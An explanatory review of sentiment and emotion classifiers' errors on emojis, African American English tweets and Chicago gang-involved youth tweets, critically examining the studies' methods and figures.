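Older classifiers often cannot process emojis. BERT's original vocabulary lacks most of them, and each missing one is replaced by the same marker for an unknown symbol. One common fix is to replace the emoji with its name before classification. The documentation for *vader sentiment* lists "translating" emojis this way among the features of VADER, the word-list program. *vader_sentiment 0.1.0*, a version in the programming language Rust, loads scored words from one file and emojis from another, and both files stay the same until someone edits them.

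Suppose someone posts "my brother just waved at a mannequin" with one emoji for laughter. None of those words is emotional, so the label depends on the emoji. Suppose, with invented scores, that the word list gives "crying" −2, "tears" −1 and "joy" +3, and has no entry for "skull". VADER adds the word scores and divides the sum *s* by √(*s*² + 15), which keeps the result between −1 and 1.

| Emoji | Text the classifier scores | Sum | Final score | Label |
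|---|---|---|---|---|
| 💀 | my brother just waved at a mannequin skull | 0 | 0 | neutral |
| 😭 | my brother just waved at a mannequin loudly crying face | −2 | −0.46 | negative |
| 😂 | my brother just waved at a mannequin face with tears of joy | 2 | 0.46 | positive |

The same joke gets three different labels depending on the emoji. The post with the skull comes out neutral, a salience error, because the word list has no entry for "skull". The post with the crying face comes out negative, a valence error, and the skull post would too if the list had a negative entry for "skull". Only the third post is correctly labeled positive, because its emoji has "joy" in its name.

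A transformer fine-tuned on tweets in which emoji have been replaced by their names has a better chance, because it can learn that "skull" at the end of a funny story means laughter. But the replacement makes the emoji indistinguishable from the ordinary word, so tweets about finding a skull on a beach are treated as further examples of the same symbol. A transformer that keeps the emoji as a separate symbol avoids this problem.

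As a baseline for their own method, Zhou and colleagues also replaced eight new emojis, which the model had never seen, with their names. This raised accuracy for five emojis and lowered it for three. The largest gain was from 49% to 67%, and the largest loss was from 80% to 68%. Neither the skull nor the crying face was among the eight. Recent models have seen both of these older emojis many times, so replacing them with names can help less and hurt more.

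The reference labels in that test came from GPT-3.5, not from people. The researchers justified this by showing that GPT-3.5 matched human labels on 77% of 1,000 benchmark tweets, about as often as individual human labellers did. But the benchmark dates from 2015, five years before the eight emojis came out, so the comparison didn't test whether GPT-3.5 understood them.

### Why word-list scores are a poor guide to an emoji's sentiment

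Researchers sometimes track an emoji's sentiment over time by scoring the tweets that contain it. Zhou and colleagues did this with VADER for five emojis released in 2018, averaging the scores over two-month periods. Most averages stayed flat, but the average for the pleading face (a face with big, wet eyes) rose for the first eight months.

One reason the procedure is partly circular is that VADER scores the emoji along with the rest of the tweet. If the emoji stays in, every tweet with a crying face starts with the penalty for "crying", and the average will make it look as if people use the emoji when they are sad. That result only repeats what was already in the word list. The penalty is the same every month, though, so it cannot explain a steady rise like the pleading face's.

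The second reason is more serious for youth slang. People who use the skull for laughter also write "I'm dead" and "I'm crying", which the same word list scores as negative. An analyst would conclude that skulls appear in unhappy tweets and might then add "skull" to the list with a negative score, making the next analysis less accurate. A new slang phrase can also change the average score when people's feelings have not changed.

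The pleading-face result is still fairly reliable despite this problem, because the researchers also looked for words that appeared with the emoji more often than chance would predict. In October 2018 these included "sad" and "sorry", and a year later "prettiest", "precious" and "cutest". The neighbouring-word study of the skull didn't use sentiment scores, which is a good reason to trust it more than any VADER chart of the same emoji.

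### How much readers disagree

Knowing how often people disagree about an emoji's sentiment helps in judging a classifier's errors. The usual figure is 25%, from Miller, Thebault-Spieker and colleagues (2016). *“Blissfully happy” or “ready to fight”* asked 304 American adults to rate the sentiment of popular face and person emojis, as drawn by five companies, from −5 to 5. The figure is how often two people who rated the same drawing disagreed on whether it was positive, neutral or negative. The most divisive was Microsoft's drawing of a laughing face with tightly closed eyes, which 54% rated positive and 44% negative.

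That number should be read with caution because the participants saw the emojis without text, whereas a classifier normally has the rest of the post. Their average age was 38.6 and the youngest was 19, so the survey provides almost no evidence about teenagers. The emoji drawings are also ten years old. Text may help less than expected, though. *Adolescent Emoji Use in Text-Based Messaging* (Minich, Kerr and Moreno, 2025) reports that a later experiment by the group that ran the survey still found confusion when the emojis came with relevant text. It also cites a study in which some readers took the loudly crying face as sadness and others as sarcasm or exaggeration. That study is the closest thing here to a measurement of how people read the crying face, for which there is much less evidence than for the skull.

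Press stories about how each generation uses emojis tend to rest on a few interviews, so even a small survey is better evidence, but most surveys measure something slightly different.

In *Individual differences in emoji comprehension* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 523 English and Chinese adults matched 24 emojis to six emotions. Depending on the drawing, English participants labelled the sad emojis "sad" 91 to 99% of the time, and Chinese participants 56 to 62%. Older participants were less accurate on sad, angry, surprised and fearful emojis, though not on happy ones. The study counted an answer as accurate if it matched the intended emotion, so a lower score may only mean that a group uses the emoji differently.

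As a possible explanation for the cultural gap, the study mentions earlier research suggesting that Chinese users seldom use the happy emoji for happiness and use it for sarcasm instead. Its own results neither support nor refute this, because although Chinese participants chose "happy" for the happy emojis 90 to 95% of the time, "sarcastic" was not among the six options.

In *People's Views on Smiley Emoji on WeChat Platform, Positive Emotion and Sarcasm*, Shi (2026) asked participants to rate emojis from WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, from 1 to 5 on how well each expressed joy, praise and sarcasm.

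| WeChat's "Smile" emoji | Aged 18–25 (21 people) | Over 40 (8 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 2.05 | 4.63 |
| Praise | 1.90 | 4.13 |
| Sarcasm | 4.29 | 1.25 |

The two groups read the same face in almost opposite ways. The three-point gap between them is far wider than the spread within either group, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the older group was eight people who followed a link to an online questionnaire, and they may not resemble other Chinese people over 40. If the result holds up, the claim that Chinese users use the smile for sarcasm is really about young Chinese users. The older group also rated their own emoji skills at 9.4 out of 10, against 8.4 for the younger group, so asking people whether they understand emojis is not a good way to choose labellers.

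American teenagers described something similar in six online focus groups that Minich and colleagues ran with 31 adolescents, average age 16, about their private messages. Participants talked about using emojis ironically or insincerely more often than sincerely. Several said they use the plain smile 🙂 sarcastically or to mean "smiling through the pain", as in a text about being awake at 5 a.m. Some send strings of random emojis after either losing or winning a game. They said they switch to literal meanings when writing to adults.

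The skull did not come up in the published discussion. Errors on the smiling emoji would mostly be the opposite of errors on the skull, because a classifier that reads the smile literally labels an unhappy message positive. A classifier corrected only for skulls and crying faces would still make this mistake.

### Tests of language models

Large language models receive the emoji itself and contain a lot of information about how people use it, but it is less clear how well they apply that information. For *EMODIS*, Huang, Yu and Yi (2025) wrote 1,000 sentences that each contain an ambiguous emoji. Each sentence comes with two short contexts that call for different readings, and a model has to identify the emoji's meaning in each. For instance, a bomb emoji posted "after the announcement" could mean shocking news or a real weapon.

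People got both readings right for 88.5% of the sentences, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4, the best model, and 48.0% for Gemini 2.5. Telling a joke from grief requires judging tone and social attitude. On sentences that depended on either, people scored 89.3%, GPT-4 54.2%, and Gemini 28.5%.

The study also reports that GPT-4 gave different answers to the two contexts in only 41% of cases. This is inconsistent with it getting both right 59% of the time on the same sentences, because the two correct answers always differ. The accuracy figures look more reliable, because human checkers agreed with the automatic marking more than 90% of the time. The models tested are also well behind today's.

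When the models were wrong, they had usually chosen the figurative meaning. The literal meaning of the red lantern was correct in half of 34 cases, but the small model LLaMA-7B chose the figurative one 32 times and GPT-4 chose it 19 times. Word lists make the opposite error. A model with this bias would understand a skull used for laughter but might miss the rare skull posted about a death.

Zheng, Lyu and Luo (2025), in *Irony in Emojis*, also found a lean towards the non-literal, but their comparison is weaker. They asked GPT-4o how likely it would be to use each of 82 emojis to be ironic, and compared its ratings with how ironic five Chinese postgraduates had found posts containing those emojis on Weibo, a Chinese social network. GPT-4o's ratings averaged 2.21 on a five-point scale and the human ones 1.73. But the two sets of ratings measure different things, since a smirk may be the obvious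 choice for someone being ironic even if most posts with a smirk are sincere. GPT-4o's ratings also fell as the age given in the prompt rose, which fits the WeChat survey, but there were no human ratings by age to compare them with.

None of these tests measured how often a model or sentiment classifier labels a skull or crying-face emoji negative when it is used for laughter, and no published error rate was found for either emoji. The reasons to expect this error are that the emojis' names are negative, some programs use those names, and by 2014 the skull mainly meant laughter on Twitter.

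A simple study could measure the error rate by collecting posts whose young writers confirm that they were laughing and running each one through a classifier four times: with the emoji intact, with the emoji replaced by its name, with the emoji removed, and with 😂 in its place. The first run would give the classifier's own error rate, and comparing it with the second would show how much error is added by converting the emoji to its name.

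## Los Angeles tweets in African American English: false anger and missed joy

African American English (AAE), which some researchers call African American Vernacular English, has its own grammar, and grammar changes far more slowly than slang. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) gives the examples "he be walking to school", where "be" marks a habit, and "she fun", which leaves out "is". A classifier trained on few such sentences has to judge their tone mostly from individual words.

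Ways of joking differ too. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) point out that White readers may take "You're a fool" as an insult when Black friends mean it as banter. A speaker may say "Get your lazy behind out of bed" instead of "Get out of bed" to make the request more entertaining. Dorn and colleagues also cite psychological studies in which White people read positive or ambiguous expressions by Black people as negative or angry. A classifier could learn the same tendency from its training labels, so they tested whether emotion classifiers detect anger in AAE tweets that aren't angry.

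### Scoring tweets for dialect

The team started with 5.8 million location-tagged tweets from Los Angeles County, posted between September 2010 and November 2014. They dropped very short tweets and tweets with links, which left 2.7 million. They also replaced every emoji with its name.

They then gave each tweet a dialect density score, which estimates how much AAE it contains. The score is the average of 15 features, each scaled from 0 to 1. Some are grammatical, such as the habitual "be", the missing "is", and "done" for a completed action ("she done left already"). Others are words or spellings: "ain't", abbreviations like "iont" for "I don't", a list of slang that includes "finna" and "tryna", the n-word, and "ass" as an intensifier or pronoun ("I divorced his ass").

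The invented tweet "she done left already and I ain't even mad" has two AAE features. If each feature scores either 0 or 1, the tweet's density is 2/15, or 0.13, and a tweet with one feature scores 0.067. Dorn and colleagues counted a tweet as high in AAE from 0.07 upwards, so two features are enough, even if they are the n-word and "tryna" and the tweet has no AAE grammar.

The score correlates at 0.68 with the share of African American residents in the neighbourhood a tweet came from, and at −0.66 with the share of White residents. These correlations are decent evidence that the score measures something about AAE across the city, but weaker evidence about any single tweet, because people of other backgrounds use some of these words and several features rely on grammar-analysis software known to work poorly on AAE.

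### Who supplied the labels

Twelve people (eleven, according to the paper's introduction) labelled a sample of 875 tweets, about half of them high in AAE. They rated each of seven emotions as absent, slight or strong. Three annotators were African American speakers of AAE (the ingroup) and nine did not speak AAE (the outgroup).

Only ingroup ratings counted towards the reference label for the 406 high-AAE tweets, while everyone's ratings counted for the 468 low-AAE tweets. The researchers call the labels "silver" rather than gold because three people cannot represent a whole community.

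Ingroup annotators found more of every emotion than outgroup annotators did in both sets of tweets, except that outgroup annotators found more disgust in the high-AAE tweets. Ingroup annotators also agreed with each other more about anger. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.71, compared with 0.50 among outgroup annotators.

### Results by model

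To choose classifiers, the team looked through 21 recent papers with "emotion" in the title from four conferences on social media and computational social science. Three of the papers used SpanEmo (Alhuzali and Ananiadou, 2021), a BERT model that takes the names of the emotions as input along with the tweet. It gives each emotion its own score from 0 to 1, so a tweet can count as both angry and joyful. The English version was trained on 6,838 labelled tweets.

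The study also tested a version of RoBERTa fine-tuned on Reddit comments, the NRC word list, and four prompted language models: GPT-4o-mini, Latimer (a chatbot built on an OpenAI model and aimed at Black and Brown users), Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Agreement with human annotators was barely above chance, and sometimes below it, for NRC, Llama and DeepSeek, so the comparison of error rates covers only the other four.

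| Classifier | Average F1 | False alarm rate for anger | High-AAE rate ÷ low-AAE rate | Miss rate for joy | High-AAE rate ÷ low-AAE rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 12% | 2.8 | 9% | 4.0 |
| Latimer | 0.56 | 11% | 2.6 | 8% | 3.5 |
| RoBERTa | 0.46 | 15% | 2.3 | not given | not given |
| SpanEmo | 0.45 | 37% | 2.3 | 11% | 1.8 |

All four models falsely detected anger more than twice as often in high-AAE tweets as in low-AAE ones. SpanEmo and RoBERTa tied for the smallest ratio, but SpanEmo had by far the largest gap in percentage points, with a false alarm rate of 25% on low-AAE tweets and 60% on high-AAE ones. GPT-4o-mini missed joy four times as often in high-AAE tweets.

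Disgust followed the same pattern as anger in every model except SpanEmo, and GPT-4o-mini falsely reported it 2.9 times as often in high-AAE tweets as in low-AAE tweets. False reports of joy were more common in low-AAE tweets, where GPT-4o-mini made them 1.6 times as often.

This does not show up in the usual summary figures. GPT-4o-mini's average precision across the emotions was 0.55 on the whole sample and 0.57 on the high-AAE tweets, and its average recall was 0.70 and 0.69, respectively.

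### What false alarms do to a comparison

Suppose someone uses SpanEmo to compare two groups of 1,000 tweets, one low in AAE and one high. In each group, 200 tweets express anger, and the classifier detects 160 of them.

- **Low-AAE group:** 25% of the 800 other tweets are false alarms, which is 200. The tool reports 160 + 200 = 360 angry tweets, or 36%.
- **High-AAE group:** 60% of the 800 other tweets are false alarms, which is 480. The tool reports 160 + 480 = 640 angry tweets, or 64%.

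The groups are equally angry, but a chart would show one as nearly twice as angry as the other.

The tweets in the study differed from this example, and the published error rates are enough to work out roughly how. SpanEmo caught 91% of the angry tweets, and 49% of its anger labels were correct. If *A* tweets were angry, it made about 0.91*A* correct anger labels and 0.95*A* false alarms. Those false alarms were 37% of the non-angry tweets, so 0.95*A* = 0.37 × (874 − *A*), which gives *A* ≈ 245. The rates of 25% and 60% then show how the non-angry tweets divide between the two halves. The last row below assumes that SpanEmo caught 91% of the angry tweets in each half.

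| | High-AAE tweets (406) | Low-AAE tweets (468) |
|---|---|---|
| Angry according to the reference labels | about 190 (47%) | about 55 (12%) |
| Not angry | about 215 | about 415 |
| Angry according to SpanEmo | about 300 (75%) | about 155 (33%) |

Nearly half of the high-AAE tweets already had anger in their reference labels. SpanEmo raised that share by 28 percentage points and the share in the other half of the sample by 21. It therefore exaggerated anger in both halves of this sample, and widened the gap between them only from about 35 points to about 42.

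This means that the 64% and 36% in the example show how these error rates can affect two equally angry groups, not what happened in Los Angeles. It does not mean that AAE speakers are angrier. Two of the 15 dialect features are swear words, which people use when angry as well as at other times, so tweets that score high tend to be more heated. Only ingroup annotators labelled the high-AAE half, and they also found more anger across all tweets than the other annotators did.

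### Swearing as a cue for anger

Dorn and colleagues suspected that the classifiers were reacting to swearing. To test this, they fitted a linear regression for each annotator and classifier, predicting the emotion label from the dialect features. A large coefficient means the label changes a lot when the feature is present.

The n-word had the strongest influence on outgroup annotators, with an average coefficient size of 0.29 across the emotions, compared with 0.17 for ingroup annotators. "Ass" had the strongest influence on the classifiers (0.24, compared with 0.17 for ingroup annotators), followed by the n-word (0.20). The strongest feature for ingroup annotators was the grammatical "done" (0.29).

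The evidence is good for outgroup annotators but less convincing for the classifiers, because average coefficients of 0.20 and 0.17 hardly differ. The averages also include only statistically significant coefficients, which tends to inflate them. Dialect features explained 27% of the variation in SpanEmo's anger labels, 20% in the ingroup annotators' and 17% in GPT-4o-mini's. Swearing may well explain many of SpanEmo's errors on anger, but the regressions don't show that it explains GPT-4o-mini's.

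Training data is a plausible reason for SpanEmo's errors. Alhuzali and Ananiadou found that "pissed", "idiots" and "dammit" were among the five words their model linked most closely to anger. Those links are sensible for most tweets, but if the training tweets contain little friendly swearing, the model can't learn from them that "dammit" can also be a joke.

The Reddit comments used to train RoBERTa have a different gap. *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021) reports that they were filtered to reduce profanity, so the model saw relatively little swearing of either kind. *GoEmotions* (2020), which introduced the dataset, reports that all 82 raters were native English speakers from India and that they saw each comment without its author or forum. The raters were therefore outsiders to almost every community on Reddit, including Black Americans.

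Researchers had already found the same problem in programs that detect hate speech and offensive language. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) names the reclaimed n-word as a particularly common source of false alarms. The word appeared in about 2.25% of tweets whose language resembled that of Black Americans and 0.15% of those whose language resembled that of White Americans. A program that always treats the word as hostile therefore raises these false alarms about fifteen times as often for the first group, even if it applies the same rule to every tweet.

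*Suum Cuique* (2022) lists comments that programs scored as offensive and that both African American annotators considered harmless. One is a message of sympathy: "aw damn im so sorry sis that is the worst". Three programs scored it 0.99, 0.96 and 0.78 out of 1.

### The 2024 comparison of six tools

Swearing isn't the whole explanation, however. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) compared three programs that score toxicity (Google's Perspective and two versions of the open-source Detoxify) with three sentiment classifiers (VADER, TextBlob and Flair). They found no statistical difference in the results when they removed the texts that contained swear words.

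In one of their examples, Detoxify gives "I can't forget you" a score of 0.03 and "Cant fuhgit you" a score of 0.76, though neither contains a swear word. The difference likely comes from the spelling, which a transformer probably breaks into pieces as it does unfamiliar slang.

In another example, Flair scored a cheerful-sounding line about friends on the porch +0.98 on a scale from −1 to 1. It scored the line −0.73 when the n-word replaced "friends" and two words were respelled. The second score is a valence error, although the researchers picked the sentence to illustrate the problem.

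To measure the effect more widely, they took more than 1,800 entries from a dictionary of AAE and counted how many appeared in each of 500 tweets, the subtitles of 634 YouTube film reviews, and transcripts of interviews with Black and White speakers. Toxicity tools showed the clearest effect on the tweets. Among tweets with no AAE expressions, the highest-scoring fifth had Perspective toxicity scores of about 0.25 or more, compared with about 0.55 or more among tweets with at least one.

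In a regression that controlled for swearing, grammar and other vocabulary, AAE expressions still had an effect for Perspective and the standard Detoxify, but it was much smaller than the effect of swearing (0.22 against 0.86 for Perspective).

In the tweets, the number of AAE expressions had a small effect on VADER's sentiment scores and no significant effect on TextBlob's or Flair's. In the interviews, more AAE expressions made Flair's scores considerably more negative. VADER and TextBlob score text using word lists that mostly lack these expressions, so AAE has little effect on their scores.

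The word list in Dorn and colleagues' study was still inaccurate, with an average F1 of 0.18. A classifier that ignores most of a post won't be much affected by its dialect.

The final test used pairs of sentences with similar meanings but very different scores. The sentence with the worse score had more AAE expressions in 77% of the 243 interview pairs and fewer in 12%. In the 568 film-review pairs, the percentages were much closer, at 48% and 37%.

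The dictionary count is a poor measure of dialect, though. White interviewees in Ohio used 0.97 listed expressions per sentence and Black interviewees used 0.96, so the list must contain many words that everybody uses. The study also has no human labels, so it shows that scores shift but not how often the shifted scores are wrong. Dorn and colleagues' smaller study is therefore more useful for judging error.

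### Anger by neighbourhood

Dorn and colleagues also checked whether the classifiers would make Black neighbourhoods look angrier. They matched each tweet's location to one of 272 neighbourhoods and compared each neighbourhood's share of tweets labelled angry with census data. They did this for SpanEmo, RoBERTa, Llama and DeepSeek. Because of the cost, they ran GPT-4o-mini and Latimer on only 2,500 tweets, too few for this analysis.

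| Median correlation with | Share of African American residents | Share of White residents |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted anger | 0.27 | −0.51 |
| Predicted joy | −0.10 | 0.27 |

Dorn and colleagues conclude that emotion classifiers risk turning a racial stereotype into data. A map of the city's mood made with these tools would show more anger in Black neighbourhoods, but it's hard to say how much of that difference would be error.

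Nobody labelled tweets by neighbourhood, so there is nothing to check the predictions against. The ingroup annotators also found more anger in the high-AAE half of the sample, so some of the correlation could come from real differences in what people tweeted. The correlation of 0.27 is also modest and accounts for about 7% of the variation between neighbourhoods.

The stronger figure, −0.51 for White residents, suggests that predicted anger was also high in neighbourhoods that are neither mostly White nor mostly Black. Many people in Los Angeles are Latino, and Dorn and colleagues suggest Chicano English as the next dialect to study. Two of the four classifiers agreed with human annotators hardly better than chance, and a tweet's location shows where someone was when they posted it, which may not be where they live.

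### Better prompts and a community-tuned model

One possible remedy is to explain the dialect in the language model's prompt. Dorn and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt: instructions only, instructions with three labelled examples, and the same examples with step-by-step explanations. They chose examples that co-authors who don't speak AAE had misread, and co-authors who do speak it wrote the explanations.

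The F1 scores changed little, most by less than 0.01. The wording of the task also made little difference, except in one of the six versions, which laid out the emotion categories with arrows, left out "please" and "thank you", and scored 0.08 lower.

With three examples in the prompt instead of instructions only, GPT-4o-mini's F1 rose only from 0.73 to 0.74, but its errors changed. For every 100 angry tweets, the model with instructions only caught 84 and wrongly labeled about 45 others as angry. With three examples, it caught 76 and wrongly labeled about 28. That is a real improvement for someone worried about false accusations of anger, though the model also misses more of the real anger. The published results aren't broken down by dialect, so they don't show whether the gap between high-AAE and low-AAE tweets narrowed.

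The other remedy, Latimer, lowered the anger ratio from GPT-4o-mini's 2.8 to 2.6, the disgust ratio from 2.9 to 2.3 and the joy ratio from 4.0 to 3.5. Dorn and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning on inclusive text makes a model fairer.

That is a generous reading of three small changes without a significance test. Latimer's average F1 was also slightly lower (0.56 against 0.59).

It is also doubtful that fine-tuning caused the changes. In a press release, Latimer (2024) describes its product as a retrieval system, which gives an OpenAI model passages from the company's own database of textbooks, dissertations and similar documents. If that is still how it works, the underlying model is unchanged and only receives extra text, and a dissertation on Black history is unlikely to help it tell whether a tweet containing "ass" is a joke. The experiment therefore provides little evidence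 about what fine-tuning on labelled AAE tweets could achieve.

### How well the findings hold up

The false alarms for anger are the best-supported result. If GPT-4o-mini's errors were split between the two halves of the sample as the table of tweet counts implies, it wrongly labeled as angry about 7% of the roughly 415 non-angry low-AAE tweets and about 21% of the roughly 215 non-angry high-AAE tweets. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large in samples of this size.

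The labels are a bigger worry because they come from very few people. Three ingroup annotators determined every label in the high-AAE half, and 24% of those tweets had only one annotator. Four of the twelve annotators also wrote the paper and knew what it was testing. But the ingroup's kappa of 0.71 for anger is high for a task this subjective, so a fourth or fifth ingroup annotator would probably not have changed the anger labels much. The sadness labels are less certain, since sadness accounts for 26 of the 42 high-AAE tweets on which the annotators flatly contradicted each other.

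The two halves had different annotators, which makes the comparison unfair, but for anger this probably makes the ratio too low. Ingroup annotators find more anger in every kind of tweet, so if they alone had also labelled the low-AAE half, some of the classifiers' false positives there would have counted as correct.

The rules for combining ratings have the same effect. With two annotators, one "strong" and one "absent" rating count as anger. With three or more, the most common rating is used, so one "strong" and two "absent" ratings count as no anger. Tweets in the high-AAE half are therefore more easily labeled as emotional, which leaves fewer tweets there that could produce false positives.

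The labelling method could raise the rate of missed joy in the high-AAE half of the tweets. If ingroup annotators pick up subtler joy, and one strong vote is enough to label a tweet joyful, that half will contain more joyful tweets that are hard to detect. Ingroup and outgroup annotators did not differ significantly on joy, which limits this effect.

The small sample is a bigger problem for joy than for anger. By similar arithmetic, it had about 265 joyful tweets, and GPT-4o-mini missed about 24. If the joyful tweets were evenly divided between the halves, that is around 5 misses in one and 19 in the other, and the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 10. GPT-4o-mini probably misses joy more often in AAE, but the sample is too small to establish that it does so four times as often.

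The 60% figure for SpanEmo depends on the cut-off Dorn and colleagues chose as well as on the model. They counted an emotion as present if SpanEmo scored it 0.05 or higher, although 0.5 is a more usual cut-off for a score between 0 and 1. With that setting, SpanEmo labelled about 52% of the tweets angry and about 64% joyful, so many tweets had both labels. A higher cut-off would lower both false alarm rates, but nobody knows how it would change the gap between them. GPT-4o-mini names the emotions directly, so the overall finding doesn't depend on the cut-off.

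Replacing emojis with their names may have added errors too, especially when a skull emoji meant laughter. If the writers of high-AAE tweets used more of these emojis, part of the gap would come from the emojis and not from the dialect.

The tweets are also more than a decade old, and the dialect score relies on a list of slang that was popular then. Dorn and colleagues had no information on the writers' ages, so the results apply to young people only to the extent that young people wrote the tweets. Young Black users do tweet in AAE, including about the deaths of friends, but this sample can't be used to estimate an error rate for them.

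The study also doesn't establish the central claim that classifiers label happy posts as angry, because it counts false anger and missed joy separately. Dorn and colleagues could have tested this with their existing labels by counting the joyful, non-angry tweets that each classifier labelled angry.

### Newer models

All four classifiers are out of date, and no one seems to have repeated the study with ingroup labels on current models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) comes closest to a replication. It tested 19 language models between January and March 2026, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

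Törnberg wrote 20 short messages in standard American English, made an AAE version of each by applying a list of grammatical rules, and asked each model whether the message was angry. Because the two versions had the same content, differences in topic or in who did the labelling cannot explain a gap, as they could in the Los Angeles study.

All 19 models labeled the AAE versions "angry" more often, by 15 percentage points on average, and the gap was statistically significant in 9 of them. Eighteen models also rated the AAE versions as more toxic, by 9 points on average. Dialect seems to affect these models far more than first names do. When Törnberg changed only the first name in a text in a separate experiment, names associated with Black Americans raised ratings of "aggressive" by about 1 point.

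The result is impressively consistent but narrow. All 20 messages expressed confrontation or frustration, so many of them probably were angry, and the extra "angry" answers are not necessarily false alarms. None of the messages were joyful, so the test can't confirm that models miss joy. And 20 messages from one researcher are a small sample of AAE, however many times each model rates them.

AAE generated by rules may also be too easy for models. De Timmerman and colleagues describe an earlier study in which AAE rewrites by people lowered models' scores on reasoning tests considerably more than rule-based rewrites did. If the same is true of emotion labeling, real AAE tweets would produce a bigger gap than Törnberg's messages.

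Some models can now recognise the dialect quite well. De Timmerman and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 excerpts from interviews with AAE speakers and asked whether each contained any of five grammatical features, such as the habitual "be". With step-by-step reasoning and prompts it had written itself, the model reached an F1 of 0.91. Without reasoning it scored 0.69, slightly below an older BERT classifier trained for the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also among the 19 models that found more anger in Törnberg's AAE messages, so a model that can identify the grammar can still be biased against people who use it.

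Researchers still use emotion classifiers on this kind of text. *Empath* (2026) traces emotions through text conversations between crisis counsellors and Black people who wrote in about grief. Its classifier labelled 5.6% of the texters' messages as anger. The researchers checked their models against conversations that people had labelled, but still warn that the labels on messages in AAE are likely to be unreliable.

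## Grief and aggression in the tweets of gang-involved young people in Chicago

Desmond Patton, a social work researcher, and Kathleen McKeown, a computer scientist, worked with tweets by teenagers and young adults connected to gangs in Chicago, whereas the writers of the Los Angeles tweets could have been any age. Between 2016 and 2018, their group at Columbia University built classifiers that sorted the Chicago tweets into grief, aggression and everything else. They wanted to help outreach workers, who try to settle disputes before anyone gets shot, choose which posts to respond to.

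These classifiers are older than BERT, so their scores don't show what a current model can do. The project is still useful because it recorded how community members and outsiders interpreted the same tweets.

### A corpus built around one account

The tweets come from the circle of Gakirah Barnes, a gang member who posted more than 27,000 tweets before she was shot dead in April 2014, at age 17. The first corpus, from *Automatically Processing Tweets from Gang-Involved Youth* by Blevins, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, contains 820 tweets by Barnes and people she communicated with. Most date from a 34-day period that included the police killing of one of her friends and her own death.

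Two 18-year-old African American men from a violent part of Chicago wrote down what they took 718 of the tweets to mean. Social workers used these notes to develop 26 labels, which they then merged into three:

- **Loss:** distress, sadness, loneliness or death. Later versions add the jailing of a friend.
- **Aggression:** threats, but also insults, bragging, wariness of attack and defiance of authority.
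- **Other:** everything else, including happiness and ordinary conversation.

A classifier that confuses loss with aggression mistakes one unpleasant feeling for another, so it doesn't make a valence error. Labelling a joke or a song lyric aggressive is closer to the errors on slang and emojis.

### Tools for a local variety of English

The tweets combine AAE grammar with gang slang, abbreviations and emojis. Ready-made software did badly on them, including part-of-speech taggers, which label each word as a noun, verb and so on. Blevins and colleagues trained their own tagger on about 1,800 general tweets and 616 from the corpus.

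| Tagger | Accuracy on tweets used for tuning | Accuracy on test tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, trained on news text | 34.8% | 26.0% |
| Carnegie Mellon, trained on tweets | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| The project's own | 89.8% | 81.5% |

The gain over the Carnegie Mellon tagger shrinks from 8 points to 3.5 on the test tweets, which a different person tagged. Annotators disagreed about words such as "ass", which one marked as an adverb and another as an adjective in the same tweet.

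To give the classifier the meanings of slang words, the team also translated about 400 tweets into standard English and used translation software to match the words in each tweet with words in its translation. The resulting phrase table covered 44% of the non-standard words and gave the correct meaning for 83% of those. The online dictionary Wiktionary covered 48% but gave the correct meaning for only 45% of those, partly because it lacks local senses such as "smoke" for "kill".

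The program then looked up each translated word in a list that scores English words for pleasantness and intensity. It translated emojis by their names, a method that misreads a skull used to show laughter as a reference to death.

The classifier was a support vector machine, an older design that gives each word or other feature a weight and adds up the weights. It first separated aggression and loss from everything else, then told the two apart. On 102 test tweets, its F1 score was 0.62 for aggression and 0.64 for loss, against 0.49 and 0.58 for a version that used only single words. About half of its aggression and loss labels were wrong, but it found 92% of the aggression tweets and 93% of the loss tweets. Blevins and colleagues valued this high recall more than precision, since a person can discard a false alarm but never sees a tweet that the program missed.

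Those recall figures can't apply to the whole system, because the second stage receives only the tweets that the first stage passes on, and the first stage caught 80% of the aggression and loss tweets. The published figures probably leave out the other 20%. Counting those tweets as missed would lower recall to about 74% and the F1 scores to roughly 0.58, which for loss is no better than using single words.

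### What earlier tweets added in 2018

A tweet often makes sense only to someone who knows what happened last week. Chang, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context*, therefore gave a new classifier some of the writer's history. They had 4,936 labelled tweets, of which 734 expressed loss and only 329 aggression, plus about a million unlabelled ones from 279 users in the same network. Their classifier was a convolutional neural network, a design that scans a text for telling words and word pairs. It received three kinds of context:

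- the average content of the writer's own tweets over the previous 90 days, with recent ones counting more
- how strongly the words in the writer's tweets of the previous two days were associated with loss or aggression
- a summary of past exchanges between the writer and anyone the tweet mentioned or retweeted.

| Classifier | F1 for aggression | F1 for loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 method, retrained | 0.34 | 0.71 |
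| Neural network, tweet only | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Neural network with context | 0.42 | 0.76 |

For every 100 aggressive tweets, the network without context correctly identified 41 and wrongly flagged 74 others as aggressive. With context, it identified 46 and wrongly flagged 75. Context helped it find more aggressive tweets with almost no increase in false flags, but it still missed more than half of them.

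One tweet it got right only with context was a stunned reaction to news coverage of Barnes's death. Another said the writer was smoking a named person, who was a dead member of a rival gang. The tweet was an insult to his memory, but the wording looks like slang for marijuana.

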